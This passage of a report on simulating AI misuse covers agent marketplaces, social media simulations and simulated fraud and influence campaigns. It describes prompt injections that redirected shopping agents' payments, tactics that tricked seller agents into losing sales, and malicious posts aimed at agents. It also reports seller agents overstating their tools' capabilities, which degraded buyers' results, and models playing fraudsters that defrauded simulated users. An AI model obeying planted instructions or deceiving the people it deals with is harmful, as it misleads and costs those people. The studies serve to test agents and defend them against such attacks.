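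These experiments are closer to a pre-release test than the Q-learning ones, because the simulated seller is the product itself. A firm could already give the same model the same instructions, and Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. But the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, and a developer would not know before release how its customers will word theirs. The German study also cannot be used to estimate how common the problem will be, because it covers software adopted in 2017, before firms could use such models.

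### Why a market suits simulation

The simulations and the German data together make a strong case that pricing software can raise prices without any agreement between firms. They also support the claim that margins are higher when all competitors use such software than when none do. They do not support an estimate of how often this happens, because the simulated price level changes with the algorithm, the number of firms and the instructions, and nobody has measured how these vary across real markets.

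Even this limited success owes much to how well pricing suits simulation. Two sellers choosing among 15 prices are far easier to simulate than a social network, and real firms broadly share the simulated firms' goal of profit. The reward for Facebook's scammer bot matched a real scammer's aims much less closely. Economists could also calculate the competitive and monopoly outcomes before running the simulation, so they knew which prices would count as high.

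The result was also easier to check, because a price is a single number and German law already required every station to report its prices before the software arrived. Stations have to show their prices to customers, whereas fraudsters try to hide what they do.

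## Microsoft's simulated market of buying and selling agents

In the pricing simulations, only the sellers were software agents, and a formula decided how much customers bought. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers released a simulated market in which language-model agents also do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these agents served consumers and how easily dishonest businesses could mislead the agents. A company could test its own shopping agent in such a market before releasing it.

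### How an agent buys a meal

An assistant agent buys for one consumer, and a service agent sells for one business. The market platform keeps the catalogue, runs searches, passes messages between the agents and handles payments. The agents have five actions. An assistant can search for businesses, and either side can send text messages or use the receive action to fetch what the other has sent. A service agent can send an order proposal with items and prices, which the assistant can accept by sending a payment.

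The consumers and businesses are synthetic. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in the other. Each consumer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or a crew that has passed background checks. For each consumer, the researchers generated businesses that sell the right items at varying prices, but gave only some of them the right extras. The small market has 33 consumers and 99 businesses, and the medium one 100 consumers and 300 businesses.

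A consumer's utility from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

*V* is the order's value to the consumer, which Bansal and colleagues set at twice the average price of the items. *F*, the fit, is 1 if the purchase includes every item and extra the consumer asked for, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price paid.

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose the plate costs $11 on average, so *V* is $22. If a restaurant with both extras charges $10, the utility is 22 × 1 − 10 = $12, and if another with both charges $12, the utility is $10. A third restaurant charges only $9 but has no live music, so the utility is 22 × 0 − 9 = −$9. The assistant doesn't know which restaurants have live music until it asks. Compared with the best choice, utility is $2 lower if the assistant picks the more expensive suitable restaurant and $21 lower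 if it picks the third because it forgot to ask about the music.

The measure therefore rewards checking what a restaurant offers far more than haggling over the price. Real diners would probably still enjoy their flautas without a band, so the simulation may exaggerate how much they lose from a careless purchase. Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes the set-up as a starting point and invites richer measures of welfare.

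### More search results, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues compared the total utility of all consumers with what simple rules would achieve. One rule picks a random business that sells the right items, and another picks the cheapest. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models beat both rules. When the platform instead gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Among the open models, GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market, but Qwen3-14b sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

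The researchers then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. One might expect a longer list to help, since software doesn't tire of reading, but welfare fell for every model they tested. These are the approximate totals for the medium restaurant market, where the best possible total was about $2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
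| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |

The totals come from Microsoft. (Its text gives $1,400 for GPT-5 with 100 results, but its chart shows about $1,100, which fits the 44 percent fall that Bansal and colleagues report.)

With 3 search results, GPT-5 is the best of the five models, but with 100 it is the second worst. A developer choosing between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would reach opposite conclusions depending on the number of results. So even a comparison between two models may hold only for platforms that search in a similar way.

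Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and they suspect that their own design choices combined with the agents' weaknesses to cause the decline. A long list leads an assistant to contact more unsuitable businesses. Some of these reply early, and the assistant tends to accept early replies. Wider exploration did not solve the problem, as Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses and still did worse than with a short list.

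Newer models have since replaced all of these. The closest test of 2026 models uses a different market, with simulated shopping websites and no selling agents. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same products to choose from with and without ordinary commercial steering, such as sponsored placement and charges that appear only late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of cases without steering and in 17.3 percent with it.

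When steered on the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with more reasoning, buying the best product 51.7 percent of the time with low reasoning effort and 90.0 percent with high effort. GPT-5's steep fall in Microsoft's market may therefore be due in large part to its minimal reasoning. But when Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 50 steered attempts even with high effort, stopping on the first page each time. Without steering, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts.

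The researchers then added software that made the agent identify the customer's objective before browsing and verify its decision before buying. This raised the success rate on the large catalogue under steering from zero to 80 percent. A developer who tests a model without such checks could therefore badly misjudge a product that uses the same model with them.

### The advantage of answering first

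Bansal and colleagues also found that assistants took the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely took the third. GPT-4o took the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7 percent. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the weakest effect was smaller. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal in 60 percent of cases and the third in 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage. If real shopping agents behave like this, a restaurant will gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

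The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have accepted the first proposal 14 times and the third once, a ratio of 14 to 1. If one more purchase had gone to the third proposal instead of the first, the ratio would have been 6.5 to 1.

It is also unclear how much the habit harms consumers. In a related test of search-result order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical in the proposal test too, the assistant lost nothing by accepting the first offer. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, saw a similar pattern in a market where agents choose among ten data tools by reading their descriptions. Buyers picked the first tool on the list 8 to 25 percent of the time when the descriptions differed, and 61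 to 79 percent once they had become nearly alike.

However, a preference for the first option can lead agents to choose a worse product, not just break ties. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Agents bought it in none of 60 attempts before the move and in 48 of 60 afterwards.

Other studies find related effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour the first option they see. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced even the other side's opening offers. *PriceBench* (2026) treats first-proposal bias as something to rule out before measuring a model's preferences.

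Because the bias appeared in every model, Bansal and colleagues suggested that it might reflect a deeper limitation in how language models make decisions over time. Later work suggests that training can remove it. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent negotiated only with the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher than the other two, and captured 1.5 percent of the available gain. After training, the agent treated the opening bids as uninformative, held out for a better price and captured 84.7 percent.

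Newer models also bargain more, though with little success. In May 2026 Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* set buying agents against a single seller whose first price was always too high. GPT-4.1 made little effort in 95 percent of the market tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently in about 90 percent of them, but still gave nearly all of the possible gain to the seller. A developer relying on the earlier simulation would have expected poor deals for consumers, as happened in this test, but would have attributed them to agents accepting offers too quickly. Making agents wait for more offers would not have fixed their weak bargaining.

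### Who writes the dishonest tactics

To test manipulation, Bansal and colleagues gave a business a dishonest description. Some versions contained false credentials or invented reviews, and others tried to frighten customers away from competitors. The rest used a basic or strong form of prompt injection, which is text that imitates a command from whoever controls the agent.

None of the tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all of them except the strong planted instructions. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, planted instructions diverted all payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Bansal and colleagues count GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's summary describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

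A developer can use such a test to check whether tactics that worked on an old model still work on a new one. The test cannot reveal a new kind of attack, because the researchers wrote the tactics themselves and the selling agents did not learn from one sale to the next. A model that resists every tactic may simply have been trained against those particular tactics.

Some of the same researchers later showed how much a hand-written list can miss. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, had a language model generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade. They tried the tactics in a reduced version of the market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000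 rounds without special tactics, every deal fell within that range. When the buyer used the generated tactics, which often rested on absurd pretexts, the seller sometimes sold at a loss. This is good evidence that a simulation can find attacks its builders would not have thought of, but the experiment did not measure how often real buyers would use them.

Tang and colleagues let the selling agents write their own descriptions, without suggesting that they deceive. They took ten real tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram, and ran every tool on every target beforehand to learn which questions each could answer. Each selling agent saw a genuine sample of its tool's output and received a one-sentence objective, to be selected more often in the next round. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, began to claim more kinds of data than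 the original descriptions had, including some that their tools usually failed to return.

With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims had no support in the sample the seller had seen. The sellers also copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly picked whichever came first. The share of Amazon questions that buyers got answered fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent for random choice. The harm emerged without anyone scripting it, and it affected buyers whom the sellers never dealt with.

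The result supports a strong claim about how these models compare as sellers under that instruction, but the size of the harm depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3.8 Flash's exaggeration became mild when the researchers added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools return. The researchers also hid vendor names and usage counts so that buyers could not rely on reputation, which would offer some protection in a real marketplace.

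### Agents trading real goods

The best field evidence on agents that trade for people comes from a classified-ads market that Anthropic ran for its staff in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval, and the employees exchanged the goods. This supports the basic finding of Microsoft's simulation, that language-model agents can find a partner, negotiate and complete a purchase.

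It also supports the finding that results depend on the model. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market with the same people and belongings, but no goods were exchanged. In two of them, about half of the agents used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, while the median price was only $12. The employees did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. If shopping agents cause similar losses after release, complaints will be a poor way to detect them.

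Anthropic's employees gained no statistically significant advantage by telling their agents to bargain aggressively, whereas small changes in instructions had a large effect on prices in the pricing simulations.

Project Deal cannot confirm or refute the first-proposal bias, because the software gave agents their turns at random and a fast reply gave no advantage. It also does not test resistance to manipulation, because the participants were colleagues and Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial.

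Huang and colleagues cite a real case from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which journalists persuaded an AI system running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, partly by showing it fabricated documents. False credentials can therefore work outside a simulation, although in this case they deceived a seller, and the people using them were journalists rather than criminals.

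Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence of real attackers. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), researchers at 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days, labelling 12.88 percent as manipulative and 1.48 percent as malicious. The researchers acknowledge that the manipulative category can catch harmless posts, so that figure may be too high, but a security expert reviewed the malicious posts by hand. These included attempts to steal login details and to make agents run commands or install untrusted software. Planted instructions are therefore a real threat, as Bansal and colleagues assumed.

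The attackers may not have been agents acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the regularity of posting times to separate automatic activity from human prompting. Among accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent looked human-influenced. Four accounts had produced 32 percent of all comments. 10a Labs also found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. A simulation that gives every agent a separate owner and an equal share of the activity would miss this concentration. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that on an internal platform with over 100 agents, some harms appeared only when the agents interacted.

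The Moltbook figures indicate how often agents might encounter malicious text, and Microsoft's market measures how often such text manipulates a model. Multiplying the two would not forecast fraud against shopping agents, because Moltbook is a discussion site rather than a shop, and 10a Labs counted malicious posts without measuring how many agents obeyed them.

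## Social media populations simulated with language models

Researchers can score a shopping agent on its task, but people mostly use social networks without a set task. The harms on these networks depend on how thousands of users react to one another. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reproduce those reactions by placing language-model agents in agent-based models, a method known as generative social simulation. A platform could use this method to test a feature before any real user sees it.

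### How a simulated network works

The builder gives each agent a persona, a short description of a user's age, job, politics and interests. The agent also has a memory of what it has recently seen and done. When its turn comes, a recommendation rule selects posts for its feed. The language model reads the persona, memory and feed, then chooses an action such as posting, reposting or following.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe an open-source simulator that can imitate X or Reddit with up to a million agents. Its agents have 21 possible actions, including doing nothing. Each agent also has a list of 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, that determine when it is active. In the X version, the feed mixes popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts from strangers that match its interests. The Reddit version ranks posts by a formula that Reddit has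 disclosed:

*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀) / 45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed starting date. If a post has more upvotes than downvotes, its score rises by one point for each tenfold increase in its lead and for each 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) by which it is newer. A new post with a lead of 10 votes therefore has the same score as a 12.5-hour-old post with a lead of 100.

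A builder can copy such a rule exactly, which makes the simulated platform somewhat realistic. There is no comparable formula for how people react to what they read, so how realistic the simulated users are depends on the language model.

### Six attempts to repair a simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a much smaller network to test proposals for improving political debate online in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They took 500 personas from a survey of American voters and had a language model add occupations and hobbies. Each run lasted 10,000 steps. In each step, one randomly chosen agent could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The agent's feed held ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't follow.

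Three harms emerged in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. The first was echo chambers, with about 92 percent of follower links staying within a political group (an average of −0.84 on an index from −1, where all links stay within a group, to 1, where all links cross between groups). The second was unequal attention, with a tenth of users holding 75 to 80 percent of all followers. The third was that more partisan users gained more influence, but this effect was weak. The average correlation between partisanship and follower numbers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation, and in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero.

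They then made six changes to the platform, one at a time:

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan users gain influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and reasoned posts | 168 | Partisan users lose influence and slightly more links cross party lines, but attention is less equal overall |
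| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost more, with little other change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the harms may be rooted in the basic design of social media, because they arose without recommendation algorithms. But the unmodified platform did have a simple algorithm, which filled half of every feed with popular posts from strangers. When they replaced those posts with posts in chronological order, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means everyone has the same number and 1 means one user has them all. The echo chambers remained. The simulation therefore supports their conclusion for echo chambers, but it suggests that the ranking of posts caused much of the inequality in attention.

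Larooij and Törnberg made each change more extreme than a real company would, and they treat the effects as upper bounds. That is justified only if the agents respond as people do. The simulation ignores the user's experience, for example, although earlier work has found that people often use a network less when its feed is chronological. They present their findings as a starting point for further research. The same broad patterns appeared in the unmodified network when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with two other models, so the patterns are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

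### OASIS compared with real users

Yang and colleagues went further in comparing their agents with real people. They took 198 posts from collections of Twitter rumours, each involving 100 to 700 users, and gave the agents the real users' profiles, past posts and follower links. On average, the simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 percent. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the number of users reached, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suspect that their simplified recommendation rule and user profiles caused this. A developer using such a simulation might therefore underestimate how far a harmful post travels from its source.

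They also repeated an experiment on herd behaviour, in which comments start with one like, one dislike or neither. After an initial like, agents and people behaved similarly. After an initial dislike, the agents tended to dislike the comment too, whereas people were more likely to bring its score back up. A simulation with these agents would exaggerate how easily a hostile user can bury someone else's comment.

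The largest run had a million ordinary agents and 196 influential ones. The influential agents posted four true news stories and a false version of each, and every false version led to more related posts than the true one. Yang and colleagues did not compare this run with real data. They counted a post as related if its wording was similar enough to the story, so a post debunking the false version could count towards its influence.

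The run took up to a week on 24 specialised processors. Simulating more agents can help. In another OASIS experiment, herd behaviour towards false posts appeared with 10,000 agents but not with 100. But adding agents does not correct an error they all share, and these agents all used the same small language model.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared the effect of a simulated platform change with a field experiment on people. They gave 13,835 OASIS agents feeds of 40 posts and replaced some of the posts with news from reliable outlets. Two extra news posts per feed raised the share of news in the feed by 4.93 percentage points and its share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows by 6.55 points, a ratio of 1.33. With four extra posts, the ratio was 1.11. In the YouTube field experiment,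 where researchers nudged recommendations towards news, the ratio was 1.36.

Agents that chose posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of their activity as of their feeds. Although the three ratios look close, the one for four posts is nearer to 1 than to the human ratio. The comparison supports the direction of the effect, but it is weak evidence that the agents were as interested in news as people were.

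Moving the two news posts to the top of the feed had a much larger effect, giving them about seven times as much engagement as in random positions. But in the unmodified feeds, the first three of the 40 posts already received 70 percent of all engagement, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour posts near the top, but they scroll through a feed, while the language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and is influenced most by the beginning. Li and colleagues therefore warn against trusting the size of this effect. Microsoft's shopping agents also favoured whatever came first.

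### The case for simulated people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that language models can imitate particular people. In interviews of about two hours each, an AI asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and some of their survey answers, and had it predict the answers it had not been given.

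Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the simulation picks the same answer as the person. People are not perfectly consistent, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8 percent of the time. That is 92 percent of the participants' own rate, compared with 85 percent reported in the first version. But always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time, or 75 percent on the same scale. Simulations given only a person's demographic details did little better than such guessing, matching 60.4 percent of answers.

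The simulations did worse in the economic games, where they were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. Extra information about the person did not help. Simulating fraud depends more on choices about money than on opinions. The study also tested people one at a time, so it does not show whether a population of such agents would interact realistically.

In the five experiments, the simulations with the most information exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, but they ranked the experiments well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. Five experiments is a small sample, but *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Simulations may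 therefore be much more reliable for ranking the effects of different changes than for estimating their size.

Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles they consider solvable. Simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups and are too eager to please. They may also give the right answers for reasons unlike a person's, and fail in situations nobody has studied. Anthis and colleagues still think researchers can already use simulations, with caution, in pilot and exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. The same is often true when a developer is looking for unforeseen misuse.

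### Believability as a test

Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical in their review of the field. Of the 35 studies they examined, 15 relied on believability alone for validation, meaning that people or language models judged the behaviour plausible or that it resembled a familiar social pattern. Another seven used such judgements as their main form of validation. Most studies ran the simulation only once.

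Believability is a poor test because language models are very good at producing plausible text. A simulated post may read exactly like a real one without showing whether the agent would share a rumour or report a scam at the right moment. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) adds that a simulation can score higher because its language is more polished, even if its behaviour is no more accurate.

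The review also gives three reasons why language models may make validation harder than it was with hand-written rules: the models are opaque, they are biased (by their training texts in general as well as by stereotypes), and they invent content. In *Generative Agents* (2023), an early simulation of a town with 25 inhabitants, agents invented six of 453 answers (1.3 percent) about whether they knew one another. The model is now old, but agents can remember an invention and pass it on, so even a low rate could affect a long run.

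### Why matching a known pattern is weak evidence

More careful studies check whether the simulation reproduces a known feature of real networks, such as a few accounts having most of the followers. A match is also weak evidence, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The feed may favour popular posts, agents may tend to follow accounts that already have many followers, or the language model may be biased towards certain names. Name bias affected one simulation of a growing network, in which researchers had to shuffle the agents' names to get a realistic result.

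What causes the inequality matters when the platform changes. Hiding follower counts would reduce inequality if agents were copying one another's choices, but not if they preferred certain names. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) likewise argues that a simulation needs plausible mechanisms for researchers to explore unknown situations with it.

Another objection is that language models' training data includes descriptions of echo chambers, viral rumours and famous social experiments. A simulated population may therefore reproduce a pattern because the model was trained on accounts of it, in which case the match with real behaviour is weak evidence that the simulation works.

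*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) offers the best evidence for this objection. It collected 576 simulations from 350 papers and asked six recent models to infer the purpose of each from its instructions. The models were right 65.2 percent of the time. Older models were right 50.8 percent of the time on a smaller set, so the problem may be growing as models improve.

Recognising an experiment seems to have changed agents' behaviour in at least one case, though it need not always do so. According to a theory in social psychology, friendships and enmities tend to settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends sharing an enemy. When agents received an explicit list of who liked whom, 60.7 percent of groups of three ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the researchers gave them more varied profiles and let them discover the relationships through conversation,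 the figure fell to 34.4 percent.

Other results came directly from the instructions. In a simulation of fake news, the prompt instructed agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the false story from 56 to 33 percent. Some findings held up when the setup changed. For example, a few agents still became far more popular than the rest when agents got to know one another by talking and could not see follower counts.

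### Missing variation and stricter checks

Several recent studies find that simulated people differ too little from one another. In a game described by Anthis and colleagues, where players choose a number from 11 to 20, language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated survey answers had 70 percent of the spread of real answers when the model was given only demographic details, and 87 percent when it was given the interviews and surveys. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulations with too little variation may neglect marginalised groups.

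Missing variation especially damages forecasts of misuse because the people responsible are often rare. If willingness to commit fraud follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average try it, then about 1,350 people in a million will try it. A simulation that shrinks the standard deviation to 87 percent of its real value leaves about 280 people above the same threshold, and one that shrinks it to 70 percent leaves about nine.

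Results can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Changing only the persona's format, for example from a paragraph to a table, shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. In their simulation of a social network, the measured polarisation depended on how strongly like-minded agents were connected at the start and on which agents had the most connections.

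Ye and colleagues propose stricter checks for stronger claims. A study that only explores possibilities should at least show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, model or run. Claims about why something happens require testing many more design choices, and advice about a policy or platform change requires the most testing.

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and keep lasting memories. The instructions should not dictate the outcome, the agents should not be able to guess the hypothesis, and the researchers should compare the results with data on real people. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six. Some newer studies follow similar rules. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), for instance, uses neutral prompts and includes a version of the population that matches real population statistics.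 These precautions make a misleading result less likely but do not show that a forecast will be right.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulated the market around AI benchmarks to test whether scores would reflect users' satisfaction better if benchmarks kept their test questions private. Language models made decisions for six AI developers, a regulator and several funders, while fixed rules governed 51 groups of consumers. Over 40 simulated months, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on the other three. The simulation was carefully checked, but there was no real outcome to compare it with.

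One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its private version gave less weight to medical knowledge and more to general reasoning, in which the simulated developers had invested heavily. Their scores rose although their products were no better for users. When Dave and colleagues used the same weights in the private and public versions, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they replaced the language models with simple decision rules, the direction of the change stayed the same on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

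These checks identify the cause of the result within the simulation, but they cannot show that real private benchmarks shift their weights this way, because the researchers chose the weights. Dave and colleagues say the simulation "predicts no real market" and offer it as a source of hypotheses.

### A feature that has never existed

Suppose a social network plans a button that lets an AI model answer strangers in the user's name. The language model behind the simulated users has no training data on how people used this button, so it cannot repeat a known outcome, but it also has to extrapolate from how people used older features. Researchers can validate the simulated population on those features and still be wrong about the new one.

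The simulation could still reveal possible problems even if its users are unrealistic. If two users' AI models keep a quarrel going all night, engineers can check whether the real platform's code would stop it. But other harms may appear only with kinds of users that the simulation lacks. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) notes that, by default, OASIS agents are short-sighted and have no means of coordinating, so the researchers had to add shared channels and group memory before they could study organised abuse.

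A comparison between two versions of the button deserves some trust if the same version does better with different language models, reworded personas and reordered feeds. The size of the difference deserves much less trust, because simulated people strongly exaggerated the effects in Park and colleagues' experiments. An estimate of how many people would misuse the button would have almost no support, because it depends on rare users and on how many people adopt a product that nobody has tried.

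Li and colleagues suggest making the prediction first and then testing it on people, as Meta could have done with its scam protections. Researchers have compared simulated users with real ones for AI systems in medicine and customer service, but none of the social media studies here made its prediction before the human results existed.

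## Simulated fraud and influence campaigns compared with recorded misuse

Researchers can recruit ordinary social media users to compare with simulated ones, but they can rarely recruit fraudsters or propagandists. The best record of how these people use AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe the misuse they have caught. Two simulations from late 2025 cover financial fraud and covert political campaigns, both of which appear often in these reports.

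*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful task even once. Performance is how well it does the task, including its reliability and cost compared with other methods. Observed use is whether people actually use the system this way. A simulation can provide evidence of plausibility and some evidence of performance, but not of observed use, because its builders have already decided that the adversaries will attack. Someone also has to think of a misuse before anyone can assess it, a limitation that Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge.

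### Ten fraudsters and a hundred users

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, added private messages to the social media simulator OASIS. Their standard population has 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B plays all the ordinary users, who have varied personalities and ages from 18 to 65. The fraudsters all have instructions to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, and they can recognise one another's posts. They start with 140 fraudulent posts, written by a language model, that cover 28 kinds of fraud from an academic classification. A typical fraud begins with a public post, continues in private messages and ends with a request for payment.

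Ren and colleagues measured the share of private conversations that ended in fraud and the share of ordinary users who lost money. These are the results for five of the models that played the fraudsters:

| Model playing the fraudsters | Conversations ending in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
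| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |

DeepSeek-R1 would have ranked below both Claude models in a test of persuasion in single conversations, but in the simulation it defrauded more than twice as many users. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its public activity. Its 1,548 comments, compared with GPT-4o's 193, kept its fraudulent posts in other users' feeds. This result is a good argument for simulating a whole population. However, small differences near the bottom of the ranking mean little, because Ren and colleagues count 2 to 4 percent of users as defrauded for six other models that had no successful private conversations.

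Almost none of the models refused to take part. Llama-3.1-405B often took no action. Of the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but only 0.3 percent of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

The fraudsters did much better when they could share information and plan in private. Those run by DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41 percent of users when they could do this and 17 percent when they could not. But the number of victims depended even more on which model played the users. Fraudsters run by DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11 percent of users played by Qwen-2.5-32B, 4 percent of those played by the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1 percent of those played by DeepSeek-V3. The study involved no human subjects, so it does not show which of these models, if any, is defrauded about as often as people are. The simulation therefore cannot forecast how many people will lose money.

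The proportion of fraudsters matters too. Ren and colleagues kept 10 fraudsters and raised the number of ordinary users from 100 to 200 and then 500. The share defrauded fell from 12 percent to 7.5 and then 1.4 percent, but the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7.

### Ten campaigners and forty voters

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a campaign to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. Ten agents worked for the campaign. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 American election, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. All 50 agents ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B.

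The researchers compared three versions of the campaign. In the simplest, the campaigners shared a goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, they had a list of their teammates. In the most organised, they also met every five rounds to review results and agree on a strategy. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy |
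|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reposts by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces almost as much coordination as joint planning. They say they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the version with known teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the prompt. Some of the increase in coordination may therefore come from agents following those instructions. With only ten campaigners, joint planning also had little room to improve on the result, as they acknowledge.

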